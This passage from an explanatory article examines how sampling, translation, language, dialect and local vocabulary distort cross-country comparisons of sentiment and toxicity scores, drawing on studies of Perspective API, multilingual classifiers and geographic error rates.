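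### Correcting for who is in the sample

In this invented example, people of the same age get the same average "negative" score in both countries, but the samples have different age mixes.

| | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts by users under 30 | 80% | 30% |
| Average score, under 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average score, 30 and over | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Raw average | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Average after reweighting to equal age groups | 0.30 | 0.30 |

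The raw average for D is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.36. The whole gap of 0.10 comes from age, which is a confounder here: it differs between the samples and also affects scores. Reweighting removes the gap by counting some posts more than others:

weight of a post = desired share of its group / share of its group in the sample

Each post by a younger user in D gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each post by an older user gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so that each age group has a share of one half. In E, the weights are about 1.67 for younger users and 0.71 for older users.

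The right age shares depend on the question. Using equal shares shows whether people of the same age score alike. Estimating the average for each country's adults requires that country's real age mix. If 60% of adults in D and 40% in E were under 30, the averages would be 0.32 and 0.28, and the remaining gap of 0.04 would reflect a real difference between the two populations.

Researchers rarely know users' ages. Language is easier to determine, and Huang and Carley suggest weighting each tweet according to how likely people who write in its language are to geotag. In the Gulf example, dividing each group's user count by its geotagging rate would restore the 70:30 split.

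Reweighting works only if the people in the sample resemble the missing people in the same group, and if the groups are based on a characteristic that affects the results. When Pavalanathan and Eisenstein balanced their GPS sample to match the population of each county, its language, age mix and gender mix hardly changed. Reweighting also doesn't correct the classifier's errors. If the score of 0.40 for younger users is too high because the classifier misreads their slang, reweighting won't lower it.

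### The end of free access and X's country label

Most of these studies relied on free access to Twitter's API, which lets programs request posts. Academic researchers could retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. SiliconANGLE's *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9* (2023) quotes the company's announcement that free access would end. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reports that paid plans followed in March. More than 17,500 academic papers had used the platform's data since 2020, according to *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023).

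The change makes it hard to repeat the earlier work. Pfeffer and colleagues used 80 free academic access keys at once to collect a complete day of tweets in 2022. The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues still uses that day's tweets, so its results describe the platform before Elon Musk bought it.

In November 2025, X added an "About this account" page that shows where an account is based and the country where the user created it (Human Rights Watch, *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety*, 2025). X infers an account's location from the internet addresses it uses (*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, 2026), so the label covers many users whose profile location is empty or unclear, and it is harder to fake than a profile location. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts presenting themselves as women who supported Donald Trump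 were based in Thailand. A study that relied on these self-descriptions would probably have counted the accounts as American.

The labels also contain errors. NDTV reported that a user in Canada was labelled as being in the United States, which Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed on the satellite internet service Starlink. Another account was labelled with the wrong country of creation because its owner had signed up through a VPN, which routes internet traffic through another place. Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature* reported that an account whose owner claims to be in Gaza was labelled as being in Poland. Social Media Today reported that Bier acknowledged an outdated location database had made some labels inaccurate.

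Such errors are probably more common in some countries than others. China, Iran and Russia block X, so people there usually need a VPN to use it, and their labels may show another country. LexisNexis' *Platform X starts showing which countries its users are based in* (2025) notes that users can also choose to display only a region. Human Rights Watch warns that the label could expose people to repression by foreign governments, and those most at risk have the strongest reason to hide their country. A sample based on the label may therefore miss many government critics, whose posts are probably more negative than average.

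The label also applies to an account rather than to individual posts. X warns that recent travel can change it, so it may not show where someone was when they wrote an older tweet. Researchers who use it should record the date they collected it, compare it with geotags and profile locations in each country, and report how many accounts show only a region.

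## Differences caused by language and translation

Analysts who compare countries usually have to score text in many languages. They can apply a multilingual classifier directly, translate everything into English first, or use a separate classifier for each language. All three methods treat some languages differently from others, so they can produce different scores for countries where people express the same feelings.

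### How a shift in the vectors moves a whole country

In cross-lingual transfer, a classifier trained on posts in one language scores posts in others, as in the sentiment index by Chai and colleagues. A multilingual language model converts each post into a vector (a list of numbers). A classifier trained on English learns a boundary between the vectors for positive and negative posts, then uses the same boundary for posts in Turkish or Portuguese.

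This works only if a post's meaning, not its language, determines which side of the boundary it falls on. *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020) treats each sentence vector as the sum of two parts, one for the meaning and one shared by all sentences in the language. The language part is easy to detect. In *English Contrastive Learning Can Learn Universal Cross-lingual Sentence Embeddings* (2022), a classifier identified a sentence's language with over 99% accuracy from the vectors of XLM-R, the model on which Cardiff NLP built its multilingual classifiers. Unless the language part runs parallel to the boundary, it moves every post in that language towards the same class.

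In an invented one-dimensional example, each post has a position x, and the classifier labels it positive if x is above 0. In English, the positions of positive posts follow a bell curve centred on 1, and those of negative posts follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. In language L, both curves are shifted down by 0.5, so their centres are 0.5 and −1.5. Half of the posts in each language are actually positive.

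| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
| True share of positive posts | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| False positive rate | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Predicted share of positive posts | 50.0% | 37.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 81.2% |

The predicted share of positive posts falls by 12 points, but accuracy falls by only 3 because the classifier makes more mistakes on positive posts and fewer on negative ones. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably conclude that the classifier transfers well.

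One remedy is centring, which subtracts a language's average vector from the vector of each post in that language. A related method, which removes the directions that carry language information, improved an English-trained classifier of product reviews in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2024). But a country's average vector also depends on how positive its posts are. Suppose a country's language causes no shift and only 30% of its posts are positive. Their average position is −0.4, so centring moves every post up by 0.4. This raises the predicted share of positive posts from 36% to 47% and removes most of the real difference from the English posts. Analysts can avoid this by computing the averages from texts with the same content in every language.

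*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives an extreme example of scores that depend on language. Żatuchin ran a version of Cardiff NLP's multilingual tweet classifier on 12,933 answers that AI systems gave to questions about brands in eight languages. It labelled 36.5% of the English answers negative, but only 0.7% of the answers in Czech, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak. It labelled 96% of the answers in those seven languages neutral. Of the eight languages, only English appears in the labelled tweets used to fine-tune the classifier.

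Żatuchin doesn't conclude that the classifier caused the difference. The English answers may really have been more critical, and nobody labelled them by hand. Long answers about companies are also unlike tweets. But content alone is unlikely to have made negative answers fifty times as common in English.

### German and the Perspective API

The best-documented language effect is in the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) used it to score 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries.

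To find out whether German speakers were simply ruder, Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. This gap alone doesn't prove much, since translation can drop swear words and slang, but Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English. In the most convincing test, the researchers translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. They report similar results, so the German versions scored higher even though no German speaker had written them.

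Other checks also suggest that the service caused the difference. The ten most common German scores, rounded to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all German scores, whereas scores in other languages were spread smoothly. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than English summaries of the same pages. German tweets without letters such as "ä" and "ü" had nearly the same scores, so those letters were not the cause.

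Nogara and colleagues also argue that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets, because the difference between the German and English scores correlates at 0.9 with the German score. This is weak evidence because most of the English scores are close to zero, so the difference nearly equals the German score and would correlate with it in any case.

The bias matters most when someone applies a threshold. A platform that removed every tweet with a score above 0.7 would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. For some of those tweets, the high German score may be correct and the English score too low, but it is impossible to say how many without human labels.

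Nobody outside Google can explain the bias. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data and that it retrained the model without version numbers. Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in 2022 and 2023, so their figures may not apply to later versions. Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

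In some languages, the errors go in the other direction and scores are too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Such errors can also hide real differences between countries. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) compared politicians in 26 countries and found that incivility was associated with weaker democracy when GPT-4.1 scored the texts, but not when Perspective did. The study attributes this to Perspective scoring texts too low in languages with little training data, which are more common in weaker democracies. That is plausible, but the two classifiers could also disagree because GPT-4.1 scores texts in those languages too high.

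### Translating posts into English

Translation lets analysts use one English classifier for every country, as the Gross National Happiness index does with its English word lists. However, it adds errors to posts from some countries but not others.

Smith, Giorgi and colleagues (2016) tested how translation affects predictions of well-being from tweets in *Does 'well-being' translate on Twitter?*. Online workers rated 5,000 English tweets from the United States and 5,100 Spanish tweets from Spain on ten aspects of well-being, such as positive emotion and good relationships. The researchers used these ratings to build a list of weighted words in each language. Both lists predicted ratings in their own language about equally well, with an average correlation of 0.36. The correlations were substantially lower when the researchers used Google Translate on either the lists or the tweets. Translating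 the tweets worked slightly better than translating the lists.

Bad translations were only a small part of the problem. Google Translate got 83% of the most important English terms and 74% of the Spanish ones right, and correcting the rest by hand didn't improve the predictions. Most correctly translated terms were not among the most important terms in the other language (81% of those from the English list and 91% of those from the Spanish list). "God" and "blessed" indicated well-being in American tweets but not in Spanish ones, while written laughter indicated it in Spanish ones.

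Machine translation has improved a lot since 2016, and a current system would rarely confuse the Spanish pronoun "te" with "tea", one of the errors Smith and colleagues found. But "blessed" would still be uncommon in accurate translations of happy Spaniards' tweets. The samples were small and came from different periods, and some Spanish tweets got few or no ratings, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding.

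Like the survey correlations for sentiment indexes, these correlations don't show whether translation raises or lowers a country's average. Earlier research cited by Smith and colleagues found that translated texts tend to be more neutral than the originals. Suppose positive tweets count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. A country with 50% positive and 20% negative tweets then has a mean of 0.30. If translation makes a fifth of each group neutral, the mean falls to 0.24, while an English-speaking country with the same mix stays at 0.30.

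### A separate classifier for each language

Training a separate classifier on labelled tweets in each language avoids translation and does not rely on a decision boundary learned from English. But different people then decide what counts as "negative" in each language.

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, collected labels for 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages, counting Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian as one. Native speakers labelled the tweets in every language except English. Some tweets got two labels, either from the same person or from two people, so that Mozetič and colleagues could measure consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

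| Language | Number of labellers | Same person twice (alpha) | Two people (alpha) | Negative (%) | Positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 0.739 | 0.613 | 26 | 29 |
| Polish | 8 | 0.757 | 0.571 | 30 | 43 |
| German | 5 | 0.666 | 0.344 | 19 | 26 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.245 | 0.121 | 12 | 49 |
| Hungarian | 1 | 0.667 | none | 16 | 52 |
| Portuguese | 1 | 0.609 | none | 37 | 29 |
| Swedish | 1 | 0.676 | none | 43 | 26 |

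The Swedish tweets were labelled much more negative than the Hungarian ones, but this may be because one person labelled all the Swedish tweets and another labelled all the Hungarian ones. Each labeller was fairly consistent, but that doesn't rule out a difference between them, since a person who always marks bad news as negative is just as consistent as one who always marks it as neutral. A classifier trained on either person's labels will learn that habit and apply it to millions of tweets.

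Even the main labeller of the Spanish tweets often disagreed with their own earlier labels. Mozetič and colleagues call such data useless for training. They also found that classifier performance depended heavily on the quality of the labels and did not differ significantly among the best types of classifier.

These labels may also explain why the sentiment index by Chai and colleagues was much less accurate for Serbian than for Croatian. Chai and colleagues probably used these labels to test the index, because their 15 languages are the same ones that Mozetič and colleagues published after separating Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian. Eleven people labelled the Serbian tweets and agreed poorly with each other (0.329), while one person labelled all the Croatian tweets, with a self-agreement of 0.781. Some of the index's apparent errors in Serbian may therefore be errors in the labels.

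The datasets also cover different periods. The Portuguese tweets date from late 2013, when the government approved new austerity measures and people reacted angrily. The classifier's agreement with the labels dropped sharply and took another 100,000 labelled tweets to recover. A Portuguese classifier trained on those months and a Swedish one trained on tweets from autumn 2014 have therefore learned from different events as well as different languages.

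Even with similar training data, classifiers in different languages can treat the same change in a sentence differently. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) trained separate sentiment classifiers for English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese on equal amounts of Amazon reviews, rated from 1 to 5. They then wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the person mentioned, such as a German pair about an irritating conversation "with him" or "with the Turkish man". An unbiased classifier would give both sentences the same rating, so they measured bias as the average difference between the two ratings.

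The English classifiers tended to be the least biased, but the minority groups differ between languages, so this doesn't show that English classifiers treat every group better. A German classifier that only counted words sometimes changed its rating from very positive to very negative when the person mentioned was changed to a member of a minority. Classifiers built on pretrained language models made smaller and more varied changes. A country's average score can therefore depend on how often its people write about minorities.

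Borrowing labelled data from other languages, known as cross-lingual transfer, can make sentiment classifiers more biased. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) reports tests in five languages, in which systems using cross-lingual transfer usually had more gender or racial bias than those built for one language.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can classify text in many languages without task-specific training. Their overall accuracy is high, but their errors depend on the language. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 250 positive and 250 negative Amazon reviews in French, and the same number in Japanese. In French, all three correctly classified 99.2% of the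 negative reviews but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones. Most of the misclassified positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but) or "malheureusement" (unfortunately), because a satisfied customer had mentioned a flaw. In Japanese, the errors were more evenly split between positive and negative reviews.

A smaller multilingual model, mDeBERTa, had no such problem in French but missed 39 of the 250 negative Japanese reviews. Nearly all of these expressed criticism indirectly or began with praise. The true share of positive reviews was 50% in both languages, but by Rajiv and colleagues' error counts, all four models would label a higher share positive in Japanese than in French, by about 2 percentage points for the large models and 4 for mDeBERTa. With 500 reviews per language, a 2-point difference could be due to chance.

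### Emotion categories that don't match

Most languages have ways to say that something is good or bad, but specific emotions are harder to compare. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) note in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* that where an English speaker would say "I feel frustrated", a Chinese speaker may not use the dictionary translation. They also summarise psychological research showing that Americans express pride more openly, while people in Japan tend to restrain it and view shame less negatively. A count of tweets expressing pride would therefore partly measure these norms.

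Multilingual models can make such differences harder to see. Havaldar and colleagues took phrases for 271 emotions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and measured how close each emotion was to all the others within a model. They then compared these distances between languages. The average correlation between English and Japanese was 0.055 when each language had its own model, but 0.485 in the multilingual model XLM-R. The correlation with English rose from 0.222 to 0.628 for Spanish and from 0.213 to 0.437 for Chinese.

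Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual training makes models represent emotions in other languages more like their English counterparts. The correlations clearly rise, but the low starting values are hard to interpret because separately trained models arrange words differently for many reasons, including their training data. A correlation of 0.055 therefore doesn't mean that Japanese and American emotions have almost nothing in common.

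In more recent work, fluent speakers label emotions in texts from their own language. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, labelled this way for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise. An emotion counted if at least two labellers chose it and its average intensity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this data.

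The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100 for three approaches. XLM-R was trained only on labelled texts in related languages, the large language model Qwen2.5-72B was given eight examples, and the competition systems could be trained on labelled texts in the language itself.

| Language | Source of texts | XLM-R | Qwen2.5-72B | Best competition system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | written for the dataset | 70.0 | 79.7 | 92.6 |
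| Russian | social media | 21.1 | 73.1 | 90.1 |
| Spanish (Latin America) | social media | 44.5 | 72.3 | 84.9 |
| English | social media | 37.6 | 55.7 | 82.3 |
| German | social media | 47.3 | 59.2 | 74.0 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | social media | 43.1 | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Portuguese (Mozambique) | news, social media | 7.3 | 40.4 | 54.8 |
| Yoruba | news | 6.6 | 25.0 | 46.1 |
| Swahili | news, social media | 16.9 | 27.4 | 38.6 |
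| Emakhuwa | news, social media | 12.7 | 20.4 | 32.5 |

The texts differ between languages, so this order doesn't show how well the systems handle each language. Hindi comes first, ahead of English, probably because people wrote the Hindi sentences specifically to express emotion and most have only one label. The Yoruba texts are all news, which states feelings less directly.

The fairest comparison in the table is between Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language spoken in Mozambique, because the Emakhuwa texts are checked translations of the Portuguese ones. Qwen2.5-72B has an F1 score of 40.4 on the Portuguese texts and 20.4 on the Emakhuwa texts. Since the content is nearly the same, the difference comes mainly from the language. Newer models may have narrowed it, but an emotion map made with such a system would have been far less reliable for Emakhuwa speakers than for Portuguese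 speakers. F1 doesn't show whether the map would make Emakhuwa speakers look too angry or too calm.

The language of the prompt also affects results. In BRIGHTER, large language models usually did better with English prompts than with prompts in the language of the text, especially for languages with little training data. *CULEMO* (2025), which tests how well models predict emotions for people in particular countries, also found that results depended on the prompt language. Analysts who translate their prompt for each country therefore risk adding another difference between countries' scores.

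### Comparing posts in the same language

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by comparing only posts in one language, such as German tweets from Germany and Austria. Perspective's scores would be too high for both countries, but if the error were the same size, it would not affect the difference between their averages. Analysts also don't need to translate the tweets, and they can use one set of labels for both countries.

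A sample limited to tweets in one language may represent fewer of a country's people. Austrians write most of their tweets in German, but English tweets from Brazil come from a small and unusual group. Restricting a Swiss sample to German leaves out the country's French and Italian speakers.

Error rates can also differ between countries that share a language. The best competition system scored 68.3 on Brazilian Portuguese and 54.8 on Mozambican Portuguese. The Mozambican data includes news and has fewer training examples, which may explain part of the difference. People in the two countries also use different words and write about different things, so a classifier trained mostly on Brazilian posts can misclassify Mozambican ones even though both are in Portuguese and neither has been translated.

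## Differences within one language: dialect, local words and topic

As with Brazilian and Mozambican Portuguese, classifiers can make more mistakes on some varieties of English than on others. Researchers first measured this within the United States.

### African American English

Much of this research uses a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues matched geotagged American tweets with census data on the small area each one came from. Their model learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a tweet's language fits each group. Tweets that score high for Black areas tend to have the spellings and grammar that linguists call African American English. The model estimates dialect rather than race, since many Black Americans don't write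 this way and some people who do are not Black.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used it to check a classifier trained on a set of 24,783 tweets that online workers had sorted into hateful, offensive or neither. These are its results on tweets held back from training:

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
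| Tweets outside the offensive class that it labelled offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets that it labelled as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The false positive rate for "offensive" is five times as high for African American English, but accuracy is also higher, probably because most tweets in that dialect are labeled "offensive" in this dataset. A classifier that applies the label to nearly all of them is therefore usually right.

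The bias started in the training data, where the "offensive" label correlates at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet is in African American English. One reason is that the dataset's builders searched for words from Hatebase, some of which are ordinary in that dialect. Another is that the workers who labeled the tweets saw only the text. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect.

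Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by people who wrote mostly in African American English or mostly in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put significantly more of the African American English tweets in a class such as "hate" or "sexism". The classifier trained on the dataset described above labelled 17.3% of the African American English tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

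Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the gap could partly reflect a real difference in how often people swear or insult each other. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only tweets that contained the same sexist insult. Most of the gaps shrank, but one grew, with a classifier labelling 7.4% of the African American English tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the others. They acknowledge that the second test doesn't rule out real differences. Country comparisons based on unlabelled tweets have the same weakness.

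The size of the gap also depends on how researchers group the tweets. Sap and colleagues found that the average "offensive" score was 0.387 for tweets in African American English and 0.185 for white-aligned tweets. When they grouped tweets by the race users reported in a survey, the averages were 0.200 and 0.135. This gap was only about a third as large because many of the Black users' tweets were in standard English. Comparing countries is like grouping by reported race, because most tweets from Nigeria do not use much Nigerian slang. Even large errors on the slang may therefore change the national average only a little.

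### Local words in seven countries

Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021, *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*) scored 73 million tweets with Perspective API to find out which words cause errors outside the main English-speaking countries. The tweets come from a random sample of about 10% of Twitter in 2018 and 2019. They had no human labels, so the researchers designed a method that doesn't need them.

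In the first phase, they looked for words that are unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. A simple ratio of frequencies would be unreliable, because a word that appears twice in toxic tweets and never elsewhere has an infinite ratio. They used a version of the log-odds ratio that adds an expected count to each observed one. Suppose a word appears a times among the A words of a country's toxic tweets and b times among the B words of its other tweets. Its expected count is k, and the expected counts of all words add up to K. In its standard form, the calculation is:

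d = ln[(a + k) / (A + K − a − k)] − ln[(b + k) / (B + K − b − k)]

z = d / √(1/(a + k) + 1/(b + k))

Here d measures how much more common the word is in toxic tweets, and z compares d with the variation expected by chance. In an invented country with 1 million words in toxic tweets, 9 million in other tweets and K = 1 million, a word that appears twice, both times in toxic tweets, has a k of 0.2 and a d of 4.0. Its z is only 1.7, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. A word that appears 400 times in toxic tweets and 1,200 times elsewhere has a k of 160 and a d of 0.72, but its z is about 14, so the evidence that it is more common in toxic tweets is far stronger.

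This step also picks up swear words that people use everywhere. To remove them, Ghosh and colleagues took an equal number of toxic tweets from each country and estimated how often each word would appear in one country's tweets if it were equally common in every country. They kept a word for a country only if chance would produce a count at least as high as the actual one at most 5% of the time.

| Country | Tweets (millions) | Words found | Examples |
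|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11.6 | 666 | muslims, presstitutes |
| Pakistan | 11.8 | 616 | feminists, mullah |
| Nigeria | 10.9 | 543 | africa, mumu |
| Mexico | 14.6 | 665 | gringos, pendejo |
| Ghana | 9.3 | 377 | nigerian, kwasia |
| Philippines | 12.4 | 575 | colonizers, delulu |
| Jamaica | 2.9 | 260 | blacks, pickney |

The lists mix local insults with harmless words. "Mumu" and "kwasia" both mean "fool", while "pickney" means "child". A word can be on the list because it raises the score itself, or because it often appears next to other words that do. Ghosh and colleagues call the first case causal and the second correlational. They also separate words that ought to raise a toxicity score (desirable) from words that ought not to (undesirable). This gives four combinations, shown here with their examples from India:

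| | The word should raise the score | The word should not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| It does (causal) | correct: "bastard" | false alarm: "hindus" |
| It doesn't (correlational) | missed insult: "madarchod", a Hindi swear word | correct: "indian" |

The second phase tests whether a word raises the score. Ghosh and colleagues wrote 33 sentences about a "person", with scores ranging from 0.05 for "The person is there" to 0.89 for "Person sucks". They replaced "person" with each word and scored all 33 sentences again, which gave a vector of 33 numbers per word. They limited this phase to nouns and names, which made up about 77% of the words found.

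An average over the 33 sentences would hide how a word's effect varies from one sentence to another. A strong insult should make even a friendly sentence toxic, while the name of a religion should not change the score. But if the classifier has learned to link that name with abuse, adding it may give a mildly negative sentence a high score. Ghosh and colleagues grouped words with similar vectors using k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters so that each vector is close to its cluster's average. They tried three to six clusters and chose four after looking at the results.

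| Effect on the scores | Examples from India | What the cluster mostly contains |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in moderately negative sentences | muslim, feminist, women | false alarms |
| Very high scores in every sentence | morons, scum | insults the classifier knows |
| Rise in friendly sentences, little change in hostile ones | terrorist, presstitute | insults it only partly recognises |
| Little change anywhere | wife, country, congi | harmless words and missed insults |

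"Presstitute" is an insult for journalists, and "congi" is one for supporters of India's Congress party. The word "indian" was in the same cluster as "muslim", so Perspective did react to it, which contradicts its place in the researchers' grid.

Replacing one term could change a score substantially. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for suffering Muslims scored 0.67, but only 0.36 with "people" instead of "muslims". Other terms lowered the score. A complaint about "presstitutes" scored 0.18, but 0.71 when reworded as "prostitutes in the press", and the Hindi swear word also scored far lower than its English equivalent. Ghosh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common such large differences are.

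False alarms raise a country's results, and missed insults lower them. Suppose 3% of a country's tweets mention Muslims in a harmless way and the word adds 0.31 to each score, as it did in the prayer. The country's average score rises by only 0.009. But if a third of those tweets cross the threshold, the share of tweets classified as hateful rises by one percentage point. That increase would be five times the share of tweets from Kenya that human labellers judged hateful in *HATEDAY*.

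To check the clusters, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country except Jamaica, where they couldn't find any. Each rater sorted 60 words into "inoffensive", "sometimes offensive", "highly offensive" or "don't know this word". Ten of the words were controls, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got more than three of these wrong. They aimed for five ratings for each of 250 words per country.

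In India, the raters found words like "muslim" and "feminist" no more offensive than words that barely changed Perspective's scores, which supports the view that the first group are false alarms. They found the partly recognised insults more offensive, though less so than the insults Perspective already recognised. The pattern was similar in most other countries.

In Nigeria, by contrast, raters found the supposed false alarms more offensive than the words with little effect, and even slightly more offensive than the partly recognised insults. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that people in a country can interpret words differently from outsiders. That may be right, but the clustering may also have worked less well for Nigeria, because the Nigerian cluster contained "junkie" and "maggot", which are insults in many places, as well as "feminist" and "africans".

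The raters also judged words without context, and the Indian raters may over-represent middle-class and upper-caste people. The first phase can only list words that appear in tweets Perspective already scores as toxic. The Hindi swear word made the list because people use it alongside other insults that Perspective recognises. A local slur that usually appears alone would never show up, so the method probably underestimates how many insults Perspective misses. The errors it does find are also hard to fix. A similar classifier remained biased after the researchers retrained it without the words in question.

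Wong's *Geographic Dialect Bias in Multiclass Classification Models* reports the same kind of error in New Zealand, where most people speak English as a first language. Wong trained a hate and offence classifier on American tweets and ran it on tweets from New Zealand, the United States and India. It often labelled New Zealanders' tweets offensive because they contained "bugger", a mild word there, or even "trigger". The conference abstract gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much these words affect New Zealand's average.

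### Error rates in 15 American cities

Ghosh and colleagues showed which words cause errors, but without labelled tweets they couldn't measure error rates. In *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022) measured error rates for 15 cities in the United States. Their dataset, GeoOLID, contains 14,090 tweets about COVID-19 from February to May 2020. The researchers found most of the tweets by searching for swear words, slurs, political terms and words such as "wuhan", so the share of offensive tweets is much higher than in everyday use. Three students labelled each tweet, and the researchers then reviewed the disagreements.

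Lwowski and colleagues trained five types of classifier on Zampieri and colleagues' dataset of tweets labeled for offensive language, then tested them on tweets from each city. The table shows average results for six of the cities, with F1 calculated only for the offensive class.

| City | Offensive tweets (%) | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | 22.9 | 85.1 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
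| New York | 27.0 | 82.7 | 10.6 | 62.1 |
| Houston | 31.9 | 77.0 | 14.5 | 58.8 |
| Phoenix | 38.1 | 75.0 | 16.7 | 62.6 |
| Detroit | 40.1 | 80.1 | 15.5 | 71.5 |
| El Paso | 44.6 | 74.2 | 15.6 | 66.1 |

Of the 15 cities, Miami has the highest accuracy and El Paso the lowest, Detroit has the highest F1 and Houston the lowest, and Phoenix has the highest false positive rate and Miami the lowest. The rankings differ partly because accuracy and F1 depend on the share of tweets that are offensive. Random guessing gets an F1 of about 45 in El Paso and 30 in Miami. The false positive rate doesn't depend on that share because it is calculated only from inoffensive tweets, and it is still almost twice as high in Phoenix as in Miami.

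Errors like these can reverse a comparison between two places. The classifier with the best average F1, a convolutional neural network, had a false positive rate of 16.8% in both Detroit and El Paso. Its F1 scores of 74.5 and 68.8 imply that it found about 74% of the offensive tweets in Detroit but only 63% in El Paso. It would then label about 40% of Detroit's tweets and 38% of El Paso's as offensive, although by the human labels El Paso's share is 4.5 points higher.

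To check that their search terms hadn't removed the local character of the tweets, Lwowski and colleagues trained a program to guess a tweet's city. They trained it on 35,000 unlabelled tweets from the same 15 cities and tested it on GeoOLID. The best version was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the best simple guessing rule. The words in the tweets helped most, but a version that used only parts of speech and estimated dialect still reached 35.7%. Tweets from different cities therefore differ in style as well as vocabulary, although the test doesn't show that these differences cause the classifiers' errors.

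Dialect does not seem to explain the differences between cities in GeoOLID. The false positive rate was 15.4% for tweets in African American English and 9.2% for tweets in standard English, and cities with more Black residents had more tweets that resembled African American English. But a city's false positive rate had almost no correlation with its share of Black residents (0.10) or Hispanic residents (−0.02).

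With only 15 cities, a correlation of 0.10 is weak evidence, because the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. But the difference in error rates between dialects also seems too small to explain most of the variation between cities. If 60% of one city's inoffensive tweets and 20% of another's were in African American English, that difference would make the cities' false positive rates differ by about 2.5 points. The actual range is 7.4 points. Lwowski and colleagues conclude that other factors matter more, especially what people were writing about.

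All these cities are in one country, with the same national news and mostly the same language. Their figures can't be used to estimate the error for Nigeria or India, but they show that error rates can vary widely even between places with so much in common, and countries usually have less in common. They also show that a country doesn't have a single error rate. A researcher who checked a classifier only on tweets from New York would underestimate its error in Phoenix, and a national average would depend on which cities the tweets came from.

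### Topic and stance

Lwowski and colleagues read up to 100 offensive tweets per city that their best classifier had missed. In El Paso, Phoenix, San Antonio and Houston, many of these were racist tweets about migrants, such as ones calling them a "horde". Tweets about the border were most common in states near Mexico, so this weakness affected those cities most. In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, the classifier more often missed swear words with altered spellings, such as "effing".

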